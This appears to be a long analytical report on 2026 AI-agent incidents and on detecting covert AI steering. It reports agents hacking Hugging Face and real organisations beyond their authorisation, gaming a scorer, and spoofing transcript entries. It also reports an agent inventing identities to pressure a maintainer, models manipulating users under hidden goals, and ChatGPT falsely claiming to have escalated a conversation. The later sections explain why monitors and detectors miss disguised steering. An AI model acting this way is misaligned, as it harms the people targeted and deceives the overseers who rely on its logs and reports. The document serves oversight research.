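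For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including chains of thought. Wijk and Cotra belong to METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt to Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

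To find out how much the transcripts were missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the actions. Some transcripts had lost pieces when an agent's environment reset. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

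Agents had found a way to make a transcript record one command while a different one ran, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such false entries. In one, a command that should have printed REAL appears to have printed SPOOFTEST. Every falsification that Wijk and colleagues found was a small and obvious test, though they could not rule out subtler ones. A victim's own logs are most useful in such cases, because falsifying a transcript at OpenAI does not change what Hugging Face's servers recorded.

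Reading the material was harder than obtaining it, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The three investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. Around 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. Sol made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent gave a malicious code change an innocent-looking description, Sol's summary did not make the deception clear.

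### What the records show about motive

To Hugging Face, this looked like an ordinary theft of data and passwords. After OpenAI came forward, the first explanation was that the agents had been looking for the answers to their test. Fortune (2026) gave this explanation and also quoted a Hugging Face employee who had concluded from the logs that the agent was mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things".

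The transcripts suggest a stranger motive. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some were probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers without doing the tasks. But in their chains of thought, they assumed that the scoring software would check their transcripts and reject any answers obtained this way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the answers would have passed.

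Agents on the board then spent much of their activity looking for ways to fool this imagined check, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face. An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 97 had shown an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in records of earlier attempts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of them and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap, since records of an earlier attempt could contain clues about the scorer. Hugging Face could not have learned from its logs that the attack stemmed from a mistaken belief about how a test was scored.

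The chains of thought also suggest that the agents had not simply misunderstood their instructions. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. The investigators found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. A chain of thought may not fully explain a model's actions, but here it fits what the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments on the scorer for the others.

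### A persuasion attempt in the tool logs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident later that month, and one of its agents used both routes. In ten of 122 runs of a cyber test, agents acted against real people or organisations without permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. It had not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do online, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

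*AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes an agent that invented online identities to press a software maintainer into approving malicious code. The maintainer would have seen messages from what looked like several strangers interested in the project, but the AI Security Institute could see from its own records that one agent had sent them all.

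AISI staff discovered the incident through unusual data transfers leaving the institute's systems, not through the messages. They noticed the transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and found the rest when they investigated. According to Cyber Daily, they began investigating within an hour. In its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), the institute says that all the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm. An assistant that persuades someone in an ordinary chat makes no unusual data transfers, so monitoring for them would not detect it.

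### How long discovery took

The incidents of 2026 give only limited support to the common assumption that somebody will quickly notice an AI breaking into a computer.

| What agents did | Began | Noticed | By whom | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left one another messages in OpenAI's package store | 12 May | About 26 May | An OpenAI team | By 26 August |
| Took administrator control of the store | 26 June | First alarm 27 June, full extent 5 July | OpenAI's security staff | By 26 August |
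| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | 13 July | Hugging Face | 16 July |
| The same break-in, linked to OpenAI's agents | 11 July | 20 July | OpenAI, with Hugging Face | 21 July |
| Acted against real targets during AISI's tests | 25 July | 28 July | AISI | 4 August |

Anthropic's case took longer to reach the public. On 30 July, the company disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest acts at least three months after they happened.

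A two-day delay is short by the standards of an influence campaign, but it was too long to protect Hugging Face's private code and data. The intervention window for that material had closed before the company locked the agents out.

A prompt alarm does not stop an agent by itself. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alarm at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including passwords and keys, and gained full control of one of the machines running their environment. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

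The true delays are probably longer than the table suggests, because it can list only acts that somebody noticed. These agents also did not try very hard to hide from people. OpenAI found many attempts to deceive the automated scorer but little evidence of attempts to get past human reviewers. An agent trying to stay hidden could make fewer attempts and keep its traffic low. However, all these incidents happened in training or testing, where developers had removed some of the protections they use in their products.

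OpenAI says the system that now monitors its models' chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, and that a second model that reviews risky commands would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each test run. OpenAI ran these tests itself on an attack it already knew about, so they are weak evidence of how often such monitors would catch a covert action nobody was looking for.

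## Whether the person being advised notices the steering

The person who asks for advice sees the whole reply before acting on it, and if they recognise the steering and ignore it, there is no harm to undo. Detection time $D$ could then be a matter of seconds. When an agent acts directly, for example by copying a file of passwords, usually nobody is reading what it does. People get the same chance to prevent harm only when the action has to pass through somebody, like the software maintainer who refused to approve an agent's malicious code.

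How much the chance is worth depends on how often readers recognise steering, and on what they do when they recognise it.

### What the reader has to go on

An official at the invented pipeline agency who asks about valves starts with the reply and what they already know. They cannot see the operator's standing instructions, the advice the same assistant gave a colleague, or the answer it would have given without its goal. They can check a figure in the memo by looking it up, but they are unlikely to notice that an accident report is missing unless they already know it exists.

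People often ask for advice on subjects they know little about, so they have little knowledge to check it against. Good judgement may not protect them either. In the University of Bayreuth's (2026) announcement of an experiment on biased AI investment advice, one of the researchers says such advice can put off even people who would have chosen very well on their own. His co-author Fabian Herweg adds that telling customers they are dealing with an AI isn't enough, because what matters is the objective built into it and who profits.

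The person being advised can also ask the adviser about its motives. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *GenAI Advertising* that several participants questioned a chatbot about its advertising, while very few opened the notice that disclosed it. However, the answer comes from the same model that gave the advice, working under the same instructions.

### How often people notice

Tang and colleagues gave 179 people a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT. For two of the three groups, the chatbot worked products into its answers, choosing them to fit the topic and a profile of the user that it had inferred from the chat. For one of these groups, a notice in the corner of the screen disclosed the advertising. Even with this disclosure, 49% of participants noticed no ads.

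Participants generally noticed that the chatbot had mentioned a product but did not necessarily recognize the mention as an advertisement. Without the notice, they rated the replies containing ads as more credible and more helpful than those of the ad-free chatbot. When the researchers disclosed the ads, participants called the practice deceptive and manipulative, so their earlier lack of complaint did not mean they accepted it.

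An advertised product may still be a good one. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested steering toward options that were bad for the user. They randomly assigned 233 people to financial or emotional decisions and to one of three versions of GPT-4o. Participants imagined themselves in three situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker on a budget or dealing with criticism at work, and rated four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns. One option was the best, and the other three were harmful in some way, like a tracker that looked cheap but needed a subscription.

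The neutral version tried to help. The second had a hidden objective of getting the participant to prefer a particular harmful option, and the third had the same objective plus a list of established manipulation tactics.

In the financial scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the hidden objective alone, 59.6% with the added tactics and 28.3% with the neutral version. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. The hidden objective alone therefore multiplied the odds of a harmful switch by about four in the financial scenarios and five in the emotional ones. The paper's abstract gives different financial figures, 62.3% against 35.8%, which would lower the financial multiplier to about three. Even with the neutral version, participants switched to a harmful option in more than a quarter of the financial cases, so a person who regrets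 a purchase cannot infer from the regret alone that anyone steered them.

Most participants liked the advisers that had worked against them. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% found the version with only a hidden objective helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 86.4% and 87.1%.

Sabour and colleagues did not ask about ulterior motives, but some participants raised them anyway. In the financial scenarios, no participants did so with the neutral version, compared with 13.2% with the hidden objective alone and 28.9% with the added tactics. The difference across the three versions was significant. In the emotional scenarios, the shares were 2.5%, 8.1% and 9.7%, and the difference was not significant. Other participants may have had suspicions they didn't mention. Still, people seem readier to suspect a shopping adviser than one that talks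 to them about a quarrel with a friend, perhaps because they know that shops want to sell things.

### When software warns the reader

A separate program could point out signs of steering that people miss. In *AI Watchdog* (August 2026), Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat and barks when another AI model classifies a reply as manipulative. The 150 participants, all in the United States, used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and then to research a work presentation.

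Ten of the chatbot's 28 replies followed a script that called for manipulation. In one, the chatbot described a hotel warmly and its rival in a single flat sentence, although the first hotel cost more and had lower ratings. In others, it flattered the user or claimed to have human memories. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative. The researchers also counted how often participants followed the recommendations that came with the manipulation.

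Each of the five groups had 30 people. Two groups read a briefing about manipulation beforehand, and one of them also had to write an example. Two other groups got warnings from the barking dog during the conversation. One group could dismiss the warnings, and the other had to type a reply before going on.

| Group | Manipulative messages flagged | Steered recommendations followed | Compared with no help |
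|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% | |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% | Not significant (p = 0.073) |
| Briefing and writing task | 10.7% | 59.3% | Not significant (p = 0.073) |
| Warnings they could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% | Significant (p = 0.004) |
| Warnings they had to answer | 0.7% | 63.0% | Not significant (p = 0.147) |

The last column shows how often people followed the recommendations. The differences in flagging between the groups just missed significance (p = 0.059), and four out of five participants flagged no manipulative message. When the researchers asked afterwards how much manipulation had been present, the groups' answers did not differ significantly either (p = 0.391).

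Dismissible warnings thus made people less likely to follow the steering without making them measurably more likely to recognise it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes. The difference in behaviour was large in their hotel example, where half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those with dismissible warnings. But it is too early to conclude that these warnings work better than a briefing. The briefings lowered compliance by about 12 points, and a real effect of that size can easily miss statistical significance with only 30 people per group.

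Flagging also takes an extra click, and some people may see no need for it. But when two of the researchers read a random sample of messages without knowing which ones followed the manipulative script, each found manipulation in 45 of the 51 that did. Unlike the people being advised, they had written definitions to work from and weren't trying to plan a trip.

People can also recognise steering and still go along with it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants who correctly identified that an assistant was steering them still frequently chose the option it promoted. In another experiment they cite, an explicit "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect of product promotion.

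A fuller explanation seems to help more than a label. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment with 488 people who asked an AI for advice on a subject they felt unsure about. The AI had a hidden harmful aim, such as nudging someone who asked about money toward high-risk decisions. After the AI's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a warning that the AI could be manipulative. From then on, they could see which replies used a manipulative tactic and could open an explanation of the tactic and the aim it might serve.

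People who received no warnings moved an average of 15.3 points toward the AI's aim on a 100-point scale, while those who received warnings moved 3.3. Confidence rose by about 11 points in both groups, with no significant difference (p = 0.658). People the AI had steered were therefore about as sure of their opinions as people who had mostly kept theirs, so readers can't tell from their own confidence whether steering has worked on them.

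The warnings also changed what people thought of the AI more than what they planned to do. Their rating of its good intentions fell by 0.84 standard deviations, from 5.0 to 3.5 out of 7, while their intention to act on the advice fell by 0.52. Warned participants showed no sign of resistance in 40.5% of their messages, disputed the substance of the advice in 28.4%, and challenged the AI about its motives in only 4.6%. Participants who resisted less tended to move further toward the AI's aim, but this may be because people who are hard to persuade argue more.

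Smith and colleagues could give accurate warnings because they made the AI choose its tactic and aim before writing each reply, and took the labels from that plan. They had first tried a language model that judged the text alone, but it barely agreed with the human annotators, who agreed only moderately with one another. Their result shows how much a correct warning can protect people when somebody already knows what the AI is doing. The dog's classifier had no access to such a plan and disagreed with the script on roughly a fifth of messages. Its dismissible warnings still helped, perhaps because the scripted manipulation was fairly plain.

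Users who resist an AI's steering protect themselves, but other users benefit only if somebody reports the problem. An official who quietly ignores a slanted memo protects one decision, while the same assistant keeps briefing the rest of the agency. Dismissible warnings lowered compliance without raising the number of flags, so a developer that relied on users' reports would have learned nothing from the people the warnings protected. OpenAI heard about GPT-4o's flattery within days because users complained publicly.

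### Does stronger steering give itself away?

An early experiment suggested that influence strong enough to change a decision is also strong enough to notice, which would make the most dangerous steering the easiest for its targets to catch. In the experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024), participants made fictional business decisions from more information than they could absorb without a model's help. Anthropic instructed some versions of the model to lead participants to the wrong decision without looking suspicious, some more aggressively than others, and included a version that attempted no influence.

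People who worked with the most aggressive version made fewer correct decisions, but they also found it more suspicious. The subtler versions had no statistically significant effect. Many participants noticed the sabotage or discovered it when they checked the model's work, while others accepted the advice without question. Anthropic thought apathy or too much trust might explain the mistakes just as well as skilful manipulation. In its summary, Anthropic calls the experiment small and gives no percentages, so the subtler versions may have had a modest effect that went undetected.

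Later experiments give less reason for comfort.

| Experiment | More conspicuous version | Less conspicuous version |
|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues, financial | Added tactics: 59.6% switched to a harmful option, 28.9% mentioned hidden motives | Hidden objective alone: 61.4% switched, 13.2% mentioned them |
| Sabour and colleagues, emotional | Added tactics: 41.5% switched, 9.7% mentioned hidden motives | Hidden objective alone: 42.3% switched, 8.1% mentioned them |
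| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Claims to human experience: 73.3% followed the advice, 14.0% flagged it | Flattery: 77.0% followed, 4.0% flagged it |

In each row, the less conspicuous version did at least as well as the other. These comparisons are rough, because Sabour's groups had only around 39 people each, so the gap between 13.2% and 28.9% is about six people. In the dog experiment, the claims to human experience also came with different recommendations than the flattery did. But the much larger Google DeepMind experiments described earlier support the same conclusion, since telling the model to use manipulative tactics did not significantly increase its effect on people.

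While designing their study, Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people and also found that the first version of their AI was often so blatant that participants recognised its intent without help. The subtler version used in the main experiment still moved unwarned people by 15 points. One interviewee described an in-between state, "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how."

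People therefore mostly notice heavy-handed technique, which an adviser can leave out without losing much. The trade-off could still hold in a narrower form, where a given tactic becomes easier to notice the harder the model pushes it. Only Anthropic's experiment deliberately varied how hard the model pushed, and it was small. Even if the narrower form holds, it limits only how far an adviser can push in one conversation, and an assistant that officials consult every week can push less each time.

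### From half an hour to several months

Most participants in these experiments spent about half an hour with an adviser they had never met, and their decisions were often hypothetical. None of the studies followed people through months of advice from an assistant they had come to trust, and it isn't obvious in which direction the results would change if they had.

In some ways, steering should become easier to notice over time. Unlike a participant in a half-hour study, a long-term user finds out how earlier advice turned out. They can also compare notes with colleagues, and each conversation gives them another chance to notice a pattern. Study participants may also have put up with bad advice because it had no real consequences, whereas an official who has to defend a rule in court has a reason to check.

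In the dog experiment, people who trusted AI more followed more of the steered recommendations (a correlation of 0.22) and reported less awareness of manipulation (−0.33). The researchers measured trust only after the task, so the task itself may have affected the answers. Sabour's participants were also somewhat more likely to switch to a harmful option in later emotional scenarios than in earlier ones. This might mean that they became less cautious, though the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Warnings may also become less effective over time, because people get used to messages they see repeatedly. Both teams that tested warnings cite research on this.

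The flags in the dog experiment are a reason to doubt that extra chances to notice manipulation help as much as one would expect. Participants flagged about 6% of the manipulative messages on average, and each of them saw about ten. If everyone in a group had the same chance of noticing each message, independently of the others, about 41% of all participants would have flagged at least one, but only 20% did. The flags came from a minority who often flagged several messages, and most people might have gone much longer without flagging any. An agency that wants its staff to catch a slanted assistant would probably gain more from having several people read the assistant's advice than from having one person read it for another year.

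## Whether a monitor reading the transcript can detect steering

A monitor can read every word an AI used to influence someone in a chat and still not learn whether the AI steered them. It should still be better at detecting steering than the person being advised, because it isn't occupied with a task such as planning a trip, it can read thousands of conversations, and its designers can train it on examples of steering.

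Advice, unlike an altered file, has no earlier version to compare it with. To tell that a reply is slanted, a monitor needs to know what an unbiased adviser would have told the same person, and no log contains that answer.

### The missing baseline

Suppose an official at the invented pipeline agency asks whether very short pipelines need the valve. The assistant recommends exempting them and gives three accurate reasons. An honest engineer or an AI trying to get rid of the whole rule might have written the same reply.

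An assistant could slant its advice by choosing which reason to put first, but every writer has to put something first, so the order alone doesn't show steering. It could also leave out a reason, which the monitor then wouldn't see in the transcript. Or it could slant the recommendation itself. If competent engineers disagree about short pipelines, the assistant can pick whichever answer suits its goal, and some experts would still agree with it.

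A monitor can find omissions more easily when the assistant works from documents. If the assistant opens 40 accident reports through a tool and then writes a memo that mentions three, the transcript contains the reports, and the monitor can compare the memo with them. If the assistant answers from what it learned in training, the transcript doesn't show what else it could have mentioned.

Readers can also see steering where there may be none. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) describe ten categories of "hidden intentions", such as political manipulation, emotional manipulation and strategic vagueness. They tested three publicly available models per category with prompts likely to produce the behaviour, and their annotators found at least one example from every model. In an example of commercial manipulation, someone asks a very small model whether to recommend Chevrolet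 or Dongfeng cars, and the model's answer includes "Cheapskate Chevrolet". The phrase could reflect a hidden preference, but small models also produce garbled sentences, and a reader can't tell which it was from the reply alone.

### Asking the same model with and without a goal

The airline voucher example comes from a much larger study by Jiang and colleagues, who built the missing baseline. They wrote 540 everyday decisions, each with two options, in 12 areas such as health, housing and insurance. They asked each model to make each decision 20 times with no goal in its instructions, and kept a decision only if at least 12 answers clearly picked an option and at least 80% of those picked the same one. About 96% of model-decision pairs passed.

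The researchers treated the option the model usually chose as its neutral recommendation and made the other option the operator's goal. If the model then pushed the other option more often, the goal was the cause, because the model clearly preferred the first option when it had no goal. The operator's instructions came in five versions.

| Version | What the operator's instructions contained |
|---|---|
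| No goal | The company's name and a request to reply as in a live chat |
| Overt | An objective to get the customer to take the chosen option |
| Hidden | The same objective, with orders to conceal it and write like a neutral adviser |
| Policy | The same objective, described as company policy that management and lawyers had approved |
| Incentive | The same objective, with 100 points for success and advice to consider what the customer wants and fears |

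Each customer also disclosed being anxious, short of money, unfamiliar with the subject or without anyone to talk to. For each message, the researchers wrote a matched control that differed by one sentence. For example, "Money is extremely tight for me right now" became "Money is not an issue for me right now."

Jiang and colleagues ran this on 15 models and collected 619,600 replies. Two AI judges labelled each reply. A reply *pushes* if it steers the customer toward the goal, and it *exploits* if it uses the customer's disclosed situation as a reason or as pressure to comply. Expressing sympathy or explaining what the options cost doesn't count as exploitation.

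A goal makes a model pushier with everybody, so a high rate of exploitation among poor customers doesn't prove that the model targets poverty. The researchers corrected for this by comparing two increases:

$$\tau = (e_{\text{goal, vulnerable}} - e_{\text{no goal, vulnerable}}) - (e_{\text{goal, control}} - e_{\text{no goal, control}})$$

Here $e$ is the share of replies that exploit the disclosure. In a hypothetical example, a goal raises $e$ from 2% to 20% when customers say they are short of money, and from 1% to 8% when they say money is no issue. The increases are 18 and 7 percentage points, so $\tau$, the part of the rise that comes from targeting the vulnerability, is 11 points.

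Across the nine open-source models, an overt goal raised exploitation by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for their controls, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers. Having nobody to talk to made no difference. The effect was slightly negative for customers who admitted they didn't know the subject, because models more readily exploited customers who claimed to know it.

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's goal, and 12 used distress or money worries to do it. The remaining model, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies under any instructions. Google's Gemini models pushed an overt goal in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies. In one case, Gemini 3.6 Flash told an anxious customer with a head injury to sleep it off at home instead of going to the emergency room.

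Models pushed less when they were ordered to hide the goal. In the open-source models, the share of replies that pushed fell from 54.1% to 26.2%. The extra exploitation of customers short of money hardly changed, at 10.2 points, while the extra exploitation of anxious customers disappeared. One reply written under the order to hide the goal reads as a balanced comparison of prices for a $3,000 laser treatment, but it ends by offering a financing plan to a customer who had said that money was tight.

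### What trained detectors can recognise

Jiang and colleagues then took the position of an auditor who sees only the conversation. They set detectors three tasks:

| Task | Question about the reply |
|---|---|
| Screening | Does it push an option by exploiting the customer's situation? |
| Exploitation | If it pushes, does it exploit the customer's situation or argue from the merits? |
| Source | If it pushes, did an operator's goal cause the push? |

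The detectors trained only on replies from open-source models given an overt goal, since an auditor could produce such examples without anyone's help. The tests used new decisions, all four kinds of goal instruction and six closed-source models. Half of the replies in each test were positive, so guessing would score 50%.

On the exploitation task, the best trained detector reached 79% accuracy from the reply alone and 83% when it also read the customer's message. AI judges given only a description of what to look for averaged at most 62%, and the smaller ones scored 52% to 53%. Exploitation therefore leaves patterns that a program can learn from examples, but a general-purpose model working from a description mostly misses them.

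These numbers probably overstate somewhat how well the detectors work. The tests included only replies on which both AI judges had agreed, which removed many borderline cases. Each conversation was also just one message and one reply, in English, about a choice between two options.

The same reply can be exploitative to one customer and harmless to another, depending on what each has disclosed. To test how much this matters, the researchers replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite and kept the reply unchanged. Where the swap changed the correct label, a detector that read only the reply did no better than chance, while one that read both sides of the conversation was right 96.1% of the time.

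The detectors also did worst when customers were short of money and so had the most to lose. In replies from open-source models, the best detector missed 28.6% of the exploitative pushes aimed at these customers, compared with 10.4% when customers said money was no issue. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because a kind reply to someone in trouble also mentions the trouble, so comforting and pressuring replies share most of their words.

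Detectors had even more trouble with unfamiliar weaknesses. The paper scores this test by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive reply above a random negative one, so 50% is again guessing. Detectors trained on three of the four vulnerabilities scored 73.0% on the fourth, against 84.0% for detectors trained on the same number of examples covering all four. Leaving a whole family of models out of training lowered the score by only 1.4 points. A detector seems to carry over easily to a new model but poorly to a new kind of weakness. An official's weakness might be a deadline or a fear of being sued, and none of the four vulnerabilities covers either.

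A larger gap is that the exploitation task would classify the pipeline briefings as ordinary arguments on the merits, because they don't exploit anyone's distress. Only the source task involves judging whether a reasonable-looking argument comes from a hidden goal.

### Telling where a push came from

Detectors for the source task reached about 83% accuracy on the open-source models and 76% to 77% on the closed-source ones, with all four kinds of goal pooled. Accuracy varied greatly depending on which instructions the detector had trained on and how the operator had told the model to conceal its goal. Besides the neutral adviser, Jiang and colleagues tried two other disguises, a caring friend and an adviser who gives only plain facts.

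| Detector trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Overt goals | Overt goals, open-source models | 94.9% |
| Overt goals | Overt goals, closed-source models | 93.7% |
| Overt goals | Caring friend, open-source models | 88.3% |
| Overt goals | Neutral adviser, open-source models | 61.2% |
| Overt goals | Neutral adviser, closed-source models | 53.3% |
| Overt goals | Plain facts, open-source models | 48.0% |
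| Overt, policy and incentive goals | Neutral adviser, open-source models | 59.5% |
| Overt goals, caring friend and plain facts | Neutral adviser, open-source models | 81.7% |
| All four kinds of goal, including neutral adviser | Neutral adviser, closed-source models | 84.3% |
| Neutral adviser only | Neutral adviser, open-source models | 95.5% |

A detector trained only on examples with overt goals performed close to chance when the model wrote like a neutral adviser, and no better than chance when it gave plain facts. Two human annotators judged 50 of the attempts to steer in the neutral-adviser style and got 56% and 66% right. Training the detector on disguised examples helped a great deal, even when the test used a new disguise.

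The high scores at the bottom of the table may partly reflect writing style. The detectors compared steering by models told to sound neutral with steering by models not told to. A detector could learn to recognise the effect of that instruction without learning anything about goals. An AI that hid its aim while writing in its usual style would not show that effect.

All the goals in this study belonged to the operator, and the researchers could remove them by deleting a sentence. If training had given a model a goal of its own, the method would fail at its first step, because the model would favour that goal in all 20 answers and the researchers would record a slanted recommendation as the neutral one.

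Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals, which would reduce the source task to looking up the registered goals. This would work well for catching assistants that push too hard for goals their operators have honestly registered, but it would miss any goal that the operator didn't know the model had.

Models in the study sometimes pushed the chosen option without any goal and without an operator asking for it. With detectors trained on equal numbers of examples, screening scored 71.9% for these replies, compared with 81.3% for overt goals and 76.8% for neutral advisers. This is only indirect evidence about a model with its own agenda, because a spontaneous push may be little more than chance variation, whereas an agenda should produce a consistent pattern.

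An auditor who can't get a neutral answer from the model might ask a different developer's model the same question. The comparison would expose a slant that only one of the models has, but not one that both share. The Chinese hospital's chatbot favoured tests over drugs, possibly because of caution about liability. Every developer has a reason for that caution, so other models could have the same slant.

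### Rare steering and false alarms

A test in which half of the replies are positive is much easier for a detector than ordinary use. Jiang and colleagues also ran their screening detectors on all the open-source replies with either no goal or an overt one, 9.1% of which were exploitative pushes. The better detector found 67% of the pushes, and 65% of its flags were correct.

Those figures imply a false positive rate of about 3.6%. Suppose the same detector were run on a million replies, 1,000 of which were exploitative pushes. It would catch about 670 of them and raise about 35,500 false alarms, so a reviewer would have to read 54 flagged replies, on average, to find one real case. The auditor could set a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more real cases.

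Srivastav and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a different test. They gave two small open models instructions that produced the ten hidden intentions on chosen topics but not on others. Half of the 4,000 prompts triggered the behaviour. The researchers made it obvious on purpose, reasoning that detectors that failed on obvious cases would do worse on subtle ones.

Simple trained classifiers failed when the topic changed. For several categories, their F1 score, which combines the share of real cases caught with the share of flags that are correct, fell below 0.15 out of 1. They also flagged harmless replies that used similar words. Larger models and models that reason before answering did not solve the problem. Srivastav and colleagues argue that bans on manipulative AI, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, will be hard to enforce unless auditors find better methods.

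Jiang's detectors generalised much better to new topics. When the researchers left one of the 12 areas out of training, the exploitation score dropped by only 0.2 points. The difference may come from the size of the training set or from the narrower task, since exploiting a disclosed weakness is a more specific behaviour than political bias or vagueness. Trained detectors can probably help detect a well-defined tactic, but there is little reason to expect them to recognise steering in general.

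### Counting manipulative phrases

A monitor could ignore hidden goals and count tactics visible in the text. If those tactics predicted who changes their mind, a developer could use a model's transcripts to estimate how dangerous it is.

Akbulut and colleagues had an AI judge search every reply in the logs of their public-policy experiments for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. They then checked whether participants whose conversations contained a cue were more likely to change their beliefs or take the action the model was steering them toward.

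People were less likely to move toward the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, but more likely to change their beliefs when it disparaged other groups or encouraged distrust of their surroundings. These correlations were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. They also don't show that fear puts people off, because the model may have appealed to fear mainly when somebody was already resisting.

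The version with a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate is harder for a monitor to detect. It changed minds about policy roughly as often as the version told to manipulate, but with far fewer cues. If each of its replies independently had an 8.8% chance of containing a cue, a conversation with five replies would have a 37% chance of containing at least one. A monitor that counted cues would miss most of these conversations, and the ones it caught might not be the ones in which the person changed their mind.

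The tactics did make some difference in the finance and health experiments. In finance, the version told to manipulate strengthened more people's existing beliefs than the milder version did, and in health it reversed more people's preferences. The judge counted cues only in the policy conversations, so the study cannot show which tactics were responsible. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure how often a model manipulates separately from how well the manipulation works.

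### Allan Brooks's million words

A correct flag is useful only if it reaches somebody who can act on it. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, believed this for about three weeks. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*, reports that the conversation lasted 300 hours and ran to more than a million words.

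Nothing suggests that ChatGPT had a hidden aim, so this was sycophancy rather than steering. It should have been easier to catch, because the flattery was visible in the messages. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), who had worked on safety at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. He used classifiers that OpenAI had developed and released publicly as part of research with MIT. According to Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming that he was unique.

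Those shares show that OpenAI had a tool that could have picked out this conversation for a closer look. They don't show how often the same classifiers flag harmless conversations. A chatbot helping someone plan a birthday party may also agree with nearly everything.

Adler applied the classifiers months after the event. OpenAI had not said whether it was using them on live conversations, as Landymore points out, so these flags may not have existed at the time. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop."

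Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, describing severe psychological harm and offering the full transcripts. Support replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him. When he asked for the case to go to the safety or legal team, he received a general message about chatbots making mistakes. He wrote again with files of excerpts, but Adler found no sign that anyone able to change the product had read them.

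ChatGPT had meanwhile falsely told Brooks that it had marked the conversation for human review as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the chatbot can't do this and can't see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation. Brooks was sceptical enough to contact the company directly, but another user might have believed the claim and not done so.

For the intervention window, detection time $D$ should end only when a flag reaches someone with the authority to respond. By that definition, Brooks's own reports did not end $D$. Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him escape by giving him a second opinion, which a single transcript does not provide. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how it responds to people in distress.

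### Who can read the transcripts

Even a perfect detector needs access to transcripts. The operator can read its own standing instructions, and often the developer can too, but an outside auditor sees at most the conversation.

OpenAI describes automated systems that scan users' content and behaviour for signs of rule-breaking, followed by an assessment of the flagged account or conversation. These checks are designed to catch people who misuse the model. An official who asks a lawful question and receives a slanted answer has broken no rule, so nothing in the official's conduct would cause the checks to flag the conversation. To detect slanted answers, a developer has to monitor its own model's replies.

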